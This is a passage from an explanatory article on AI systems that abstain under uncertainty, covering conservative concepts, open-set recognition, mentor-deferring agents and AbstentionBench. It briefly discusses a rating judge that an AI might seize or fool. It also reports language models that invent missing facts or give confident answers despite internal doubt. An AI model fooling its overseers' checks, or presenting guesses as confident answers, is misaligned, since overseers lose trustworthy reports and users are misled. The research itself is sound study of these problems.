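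It does so only because the designers chose to group by length. The calculation assumes that every object in a group has the same cost, but the group also contains any 20-centimetre screwdriver whose handle gives off toxic fumes. Splitting the groups by more features soon makes them too small, because the shares add up to 1 and so at most k groups can reach 1/k. With k = 20, five evenly balanced yes-or-no features give 32 groups of about 3% each, below the required 5%, and the system abstains on everything. The designers therefore have to know which few differences matter, which a conservative concept was supposed to make unnecessary.

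Choosing the design at random removes the need for groups. The training screwdrivers were half of all the training objects, so if the system draws from the same distribution as those screwdrivers, every possible design has a density ratio of 2. For any k above 2, the system can use the classifier at a worst-case cost of 2, wherever the hidden costs lie. If it draws only from the cheapest 1% of those screwdrivers, the ratio rises to 200, and it abstains unless k is above 200. A quantilizer has the same trade-off. The system must also be able to build whatever it draws, so the missing shades of paint become a problem again.

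### Penalising false positives

In the comments on Arbital's page about conservative concepts, readers asked whether the idea amounted to anything more than a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. One wrote it as a loss function, with λ as the weight on simplicity:

100(1 − λ) · (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) · (false negative rate) + λ · (complexity).

Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, so the description leaves out how to do it. If the training data is ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, the system lacks the information to work out what the user meant and has to stay very close to the positive examples.

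The number game supports his point. "Odd numbers" accepts none of 4, 14 and 28, so its false positive rate on the training data is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by 100 or by a million. Both error rates are zero for all four categories, so the choice depends only on the complexity term, which favours "odd numbers". A false positive rate measured on training data gives no information about regions without data. One commenter conceded that if conservative concepts were different at all, the difference would have to come from ambiguity detection and KWIK learning.

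Another possibility is to supply data for the empty regions. A reader of Alex Turner's *Ambiguity Detection* suggested adding examples labelled "none of the above". Turner answered that these would limit a category only in the dimensions the examples covered. The reader then proposed exaggerating one feature at a time. If the shaggiest training picture shows a dog, paid workers would say what they see in a newly generated, shaggier picture. The shagginess would be doubled if they saw a dog and halved if they didn't, until the boundary was clear. This could work for any feature the classifier represents, but it wouldn't find poison in a burrito if the classifier had no feature for poison.

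### Christiano's objection

In a comment on Arbital in March 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether conservative concepts needed separate work. He distinguished two things that people might want from the burrito-maker. They might hope that it extends the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intended, which Christiano felt hopeless about. Or they might define a burrito as whatever a checking process that they can actually run would identify as a burrito, given enough time. Then they need only hope that the system makes no mistakes about what result the checker would give.

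He argued that, with a checker, a learner that can form the concept "definitely a burrito" will use it without being told to, because making definite burritos earns a high reward. Researchers could therefore leave conservatism to the learning algorithm.

Generalising cautiously from sample burritos sounded much easier to Yudkowsky than defining an ideal test for them, which would have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether the argument assumed a rating machine that the AI could not seize and that would not be fooled by poisons its builders did not know about. Christiano replied that the problem looked manageable if the judge had to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito-maker. A judge that checks 1% of cases can use fifty times the maker's resources on each and add only 50% to the total resources used. It could also examine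 the steps of a plan before the maker carried them out, and inspect the maker's computation.

Christiano's argument is convincing if such a judge exists, but he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. Without such a strategy, the programmers can only hope that the system generalises as intended. Rewarding definite burritos also doesn't prevent mistakes while the system is still learning what the judge will accept, and one poisoned burrito can kill someone.

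### Turner's volume penalty

Turner's proposal, in *Ambiguity Detection*, and its successor *Open-Category Classification*, builds the preference for small categories into training. The classifier can answer "unknown", and V is the share of all possible inputs to which it gives any other answer. For an input x with the correct label y, the total loss is

L(y, f_θ(x)) + λ₁ · V̂(f_θ) + λ₂ · R(θ).

Here f_θ is the classifier with parameters θ, L is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, R penalises complexity, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. V̂ is a usable penalty based on the share V. A commenter first considered multiplying V̂ by L, then noticed that a classifier could make the product zero by labelling everything unknown. If the terms are added instead, the classifier would still be penalised for getting the training examples wrong.

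With the numbers from 1 to 100 as the input space, V is 50% for "odd numbers" and 9%, 7% and 4% for the other three categories. So the penalty separates categories that the false positive rate could not, while R penalises the bare list of four. The weights determine which category wins, but the size of the input space also matters. If the numbers ran to a million, "odd numbers" would still fill half the space, but the other three categories would each fill less than 0.001%, and V would barely distinguish those three. Turner expected the raw share to be negligible in the total loss, so he added V̂, but he did not specify its form.

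Taylor's rule determines when to rely on a classifier that has already been trained. Turner cites it as earlier work, but he wanted training to produce a classifier that generalises cautiously instead. His penalty does not require a forecast of the next input. The classifier may also leave a few unusual training examples out of a category to keep it small, then expand the category to include them if more like them arrive.

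V is hard to measure. There are 256^196,608 possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, a number with more than 470,000 digits. Random sampling doesn't help much, because random images are almost all noise. For a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests, one can count exactly how many inputs end at each answer. This can't be done for a neural network, and a tree extracted from the network may not match it closely enough.

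Turner preferred to compress each image into a much shorter list of numbers and measure volume in the resulting "latent" space. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and restore them, would do the compression. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface; in 50 dimensions, the outer tenth of the radius holds 99.5% of it. The program would therefore need to find only the outer shell of each category, though the work still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

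In his first version, Turner worried that a latent space learned from old data might bring back the assumption that new data will resemble the old. He later decided that this didn't disqualify the method, since only the volumes had to be about right, but he still required that unknown inputs not land in the areas of known classes. That is hard to guarantee, because an autoencoder may treat weird objects as matching the training data, as Taylor and colleagues had already warned. If it gives a poisoned burrito the same code as a safe one, no penalty on volume in the latent space can separate them.

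Researchers in open set recognition, who train classifiers to reject classes absent from the training data, already had a similar measure. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) defines "open space risk" as the share of the region assigned to a category that lies far from any known positive example. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes one definition of "far", in which a point is far if it lies more than a fixed distance from every training example.

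With a radius of 2 in the number game, 40 of the 50 odd numbers up to 100 are outside the balls, a risk of 80%. Of the odd numbers from 3 to 19, only the number 9 is outside, a risk of 11%. The primes and the list of four both have a risk of zero, so this measure, unlike Turner's, gives no reason to narrow the concept from the primes to the list. But the result depends on the radius and the measure of distance. By most measures, a burrito with a trace of botulinum toxin is very close to an ordinary one, so it could fall inside a ball.

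## Later work on abstaining and on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Taylor's post has had little documented influence. Turner cites it as earlier work in *Ambiguity Detection* and *Open-Category Classification*, but gives it one sentence in each and then develops a different idea. Other researchers reached similar ideas from different starting points. The closest work is Kalai and Kanade's *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), which also sets a fixed penalty for abstaining and minimises a worst-case loss. It cites work on KWIK learning but not Taylor's post.

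### A fixed price for abstaining

The fixed penalty for abstaining goes back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. In Chow's model, a classifier incurs one penalty for a wrong answer and a set penalty, α, for abstaining. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and α is 0.2, the classifier should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 20%. On familiar inputs its past record gives an estimate of that chance, but on unfamiliar ones there may be no record. Kalai and Kanade give the example of a program trained on lung scans from before 2019, which contain no signs of COVID-19.

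Their algorithm needs labelled training examples, a class F of rules that includes the true one, and a batch of inputs from wherever the classifier will be used. Nobody has to label the batch. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary classifier, h, to the training examples.
2. Treat every rule in F that matches all the training labels as a candidate for the truth.
3. Give each input in the batch a probability of abstaining, and work out the total cost of h's mistakes and abstentions if the worst candidate were true.
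4. Adjust the probabilities until this worst-case cost is as low as possible.

Step 3 may involve too many candidates to check one by one, so the algorithm runs an ordinary learning program on many copies of the training examples, plus the batch inputs with the opposite labels from the ones h gives them. The copies force the program to match the training data, and among the rules that do, it finds one that disagrees with h as much as possible on the batch. The proof assumes that the program always finds the best-fitting rule, which can be computationally intractable even for simple classes of rules. Neural networks could be used in practice, but the guarantee would not apply to them.

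Suppose the army's batch has 100 photographs, 90 of the two familiar kinds and 10 of American tanks in sunshine. The rules "tank type" and "brightness" both match the training data and disagree only about the 10. With α at 0.2, answering everything could give a loss of 10, while abstaining on the 10 gives a loss of 2. The algorithm therefore abstains on those and answers the other 90. Stamping a later date on the photographs would change nothing unless F contained rules that use the date. So this method, unlike Taylor's, can classify a novel input when the candidate rules agree on it.

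Kalai and Kanade's algorithm doesn't always abstain when the candidates disagree. For example, there might be 100 disputed photographs, with each of the other candidates differing from h on just one. A KWIK learner might ask about all 100. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm answers them all, because only one candidate is true and so h can make at most one mistake. The penalty for that mistake would be 1, whereas the penalty for abstaining on all 100 would be 20. Taylor's rule sometimes uses the classifier on the world-remaking questions for a similar reason.

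### Taylor's bound without the known distributions

Kalai and Kanade prove that with n training examples and a batch of n inputs, the expected cost of a new input is at most

α · Σ max{p_test(x) − d · p_train(x), 0} + d · ε, where ε = 2v · log₂(3n) / n,

for whichever d of 1 or more makes the total smallest. Here p_test is the distribution that the batch actually comes from, not a forecast. The number v is the VC dimension of F, which measures how rich the class is: it is the largest number of inputs that rules in F can label in every possible way. If the inputs had not changed since training, the bound would be just ε.

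Dividing the whole expression by ε gives Taylor's worst-case cost, with α/ε in place of her k, so ε corresponds to her unit of cost. For example, if v is 10 and n is 10,000, ε is about 0.03. Setting α to 0.6 then makes α/ε equal to 20, the same as k, the penalty for abstaining, in the worked example of Taylor's rule. With the same probabilities, the best d is again 2 and the bound is 0.6 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.24. This is 8 times ε, which matches the worst-case cost of 8 under Taylor's rule.

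Taylor's rule achieves this only if the system knows p_train and has an accurate forecast. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm needs only samples, but it makes stronger assumptions about the true rule and the cost of mistakes:

| | Taylor's rule | Kalai and Kanade |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | Known probabilities | A labelled sample |
| Later inputs | An accurate forecast | An unlabelled sample |
| True rule | Anything | A member of F |
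| Cost of a mistake | Unlimited on rare inputs, if the training average is at most 1 | At most 1 on any input |

The last row matters for questions about remaking the world. If the worst mistake costs 1 and asking a human costs a millionth of that, α is 0.000001. With v at 10, bringing ε below α would take about 620 million training examples. Until then, the bound is no better than the cost of asking about everything. Taylor's rule has a similar problem, because a test of the classifier's average cost is likely to miss a catastrophe as rare as the freak dilemma.

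Kalai and Kanade's algorithm handles unexpected questions better than Taylor's rule. When one arrives, the algorithm can replace an input in an existing batch with it and run again. If the candidates disagree about the smiley-face plan and agree about everything else, the algorithm abstains on the plan, because α is less than the penalty for a mistake. Taylor's rule might use the classifier on the plan if the forecast had given it a low probability. But if no rule in F classifies the plan differently, Kalai and Kanade's algorithm answers without warning, which is the realizability problem again.

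Kalai and Kanade also allow for an adversary who knows the training data, the true rule and the algorithm, and replaces a share γ of the batch. With high probability, this adds at most γα to the bound. If the Soviets disguise a tenth of the tanks and α is 0.6, the army loses at most an extra 0.06 per photograph. Taylor's analysis did not cover inputs that react to the classifier. The guarantee still requires the whole batch in advance. Kalai and Kanade left inputs that arrive one at a time for future work.

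### Agents that defer to a mentor

An agent can't collect its future inputs in advance, because they depend on what it does. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed their pessimistic agent for this setting. It tries to earn reward, and at every step it can either act or let a mentor, such as a human, act for it. It has a probability distribution over world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

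Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%, and β is 95%. The agent considers only the first two. It prefers a plan worth 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other to a plan worth 0.9 and 0.1, because the first plan has the better worst case. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers if the mentor's earnings would exceed its own worst case by more than a random amount. If the mentor would earn 0.8 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of deferring is 0.3/2, or 15%. The agent ignores the third model, even if its plan would be disastrous under that model, unless the designers raise β to 97% or more.

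Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, for a suitable set of world-models and a high enough β, the agent will probably never cause a given kind of event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to define the event, but they do have to limit the complexity of the computation needed to recognise it. In Cohen's example, the event is that everyone is probably about to die.

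These results assume that the true world is among the agent's models. The agent also needs far too much computation to run, and Cohen doubted how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. A practical approximation might lose the safety guarantee. Unlike Taylor's rule, the design doesn't penalize asking, so it gives no way to decide how much caution is worthwhile.

### Measuring how familiar an input is

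Taylor's rule requires p_train(x), which is impossible to estimate for photographs by counting, since almost every photograph is unique. The usual substitute is a generative model, which learns from examples to assign a probability density to every possible image. An older and simpler proposal than Taylor's was to abstain whenever this density is low.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely. They trained a generative model called Glow on one set of images and then measured the density it assigned to another. Their scores are in bits per dimension, where a lower score means a higher density:

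| Glow trained on | New images of the same kind | Images of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than new pictures of animals and vehicles. A system that abstained when the density was low would have accepted the house numbers more readily than the new animals and vehicles. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and stopping Glow's training earlier did not fix it.

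Better models would not fully solve the problem, because a density depends on how the inputs are encoded. Suppose pictures vary only in brightness, from 0 to 1, and every brightness is equally likely. If a programmer stores the square of the brightness instead, the density at brightness x becomes 1/(2x). A picture with brightness 0.1 then has nine times the density of one with brightness 0.9, though the pictures are the same as before. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that a reversible change of encoding can produce any ranking of inputs by density, so choosing a suitable encoding takes prior knowledge, for example about what the anomalies will be like.

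Taylor's density ratio avoids this problem because re-encoding multiplies p_test(x) and p_train(x) by the same factor, which cancels. The ratio can give the right answer even with Nalisnick and colleagues' faulty models. Glow gave house numbers a score of 2.057 bits per dimension when trained on house numbers and 2.389 when trained on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 1,020 bits per image. If the system correctly forecasts house numbers, their density ratio is typically around 2^1020, and the system will practically never use its animal classifier on them. But if it forecasts more animals and vehicles, every ratio is 1 and it never abstains.

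### Learning from unfamiliar examples

A classifier can also learn to be unsure about certain inputs. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) take an ordinary trained classifier and train it further on two datasets. They train it to give the correct label on a labelled dataset and to give every label the same probability on an unlabelled "uncertainty dataset". For detecting unfamiliar inputs, the uncertainty dataset is a sample from the setting where the classifier will be used, and it contains both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

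The second goal discourages confidence on familiar inputs too, but training on the labelled data counteracts this. With ten labels and Choi and colleagues' usual weight of 0.5 on the second goal, the ideal confidence is (1 + 0.05)/1.5, or 70%, for an input that counts equally in both sets. For an unfamiliar input, only the second goal applies and the ideal is 10%, so any threshold between 10% and 70% separates the two.

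In their experiments, Choi and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar ones it accepted. Their method reduced this error by 6.3% for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and by 58.1% for those trained on CIFAR-100, compared with Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains on a carefully chosen set of outliers. Their proof covers only unfamiliar inputs close to those in the uncertainty dataset. As in Kalai and Kanade's method, the unlabelled sample serves the same purpose as Taylor's forecast, and it has to contain inputs similar to those that matter.

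*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2026) presents a method that needs no sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. It adds a small network to a language model and compares each input's internal representation with those of the training examples. It counts how many of the nearest examples, starting with the closest, have the label the model now proposes and were classified correctly. The method uses this count and a measure of the input's distance from the training data to adjust the model's confidence. If the input is farther from the training data than anything in a held-out labelled set, every label gets the same probability.

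Schmaltz trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested them on social media posts. Each method was supposed to answer only when it could be at least 95% accurate. With the language model Phi-3.5, the results were:

| Method | Film reviews | Social media posts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the model's own confidence | Answered 98%, 93% correct | Answered 96%, 78% correct |
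| Confidence rescaled on held-out data | Answered 90%, 95% correct | Answered 79%, 84% correct |
| Bayesian final layer | Answered 82%, 99% correct | Answered 7%, 94% correct |
| Schmaltz's method | Answered 68%, 99% correct | Answered 1%, all correct |

Schmaltz's method detected the change but then abstained on nearly every post, although the plain classifier was right about most of the posts it labeled. In Chow's terms, abstaining this often is better than using the plain threshold only if asking a human is less than about 22% as bad as making a mistake.

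The opposite error occurs when an input looks familiar but is ambiguous. In the training levels of CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin is always at the right-hand wall, so an agent may learn to run to the wall instead of to the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, the scenery still looks ordinary, and sophisticated detection methods are bad at picking up the change. A cruder method, in which the agent asks for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it, works better.

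### Language models that answer anyway

Questions put to a chatbot often leave out information needed to answer them. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. More training data would not reveal the weight. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, questions that nobody can answer yet and questions whose answers may have changed since training. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting necessary information from ordinary problems.

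Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models and measured how often each one abstained when it should have. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out the missing information counted as abstaining. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgments agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference.

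Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two models with such training abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it, even on mathematics and science. They often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models fail to abstain even though they have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable.

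Chow's model suggests one reason. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", abstaining scores the same as a mistake, so guessing can't lower the score. *Twin Worlds* (2026) attributes the problem partly to training that maximises benchmark performance. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* whose title states the argument, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations".

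The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores do not cover the best current models. Newer training methods also reward abstention directly. *EARS* (2026) describes one, Abstain-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to abstain on requests with missing details and ask for clarification. In August 2026, *Twin Worlds* still described reliable abstention as a challenge even for large models, though it based that judgment partly on AbstentionBench.
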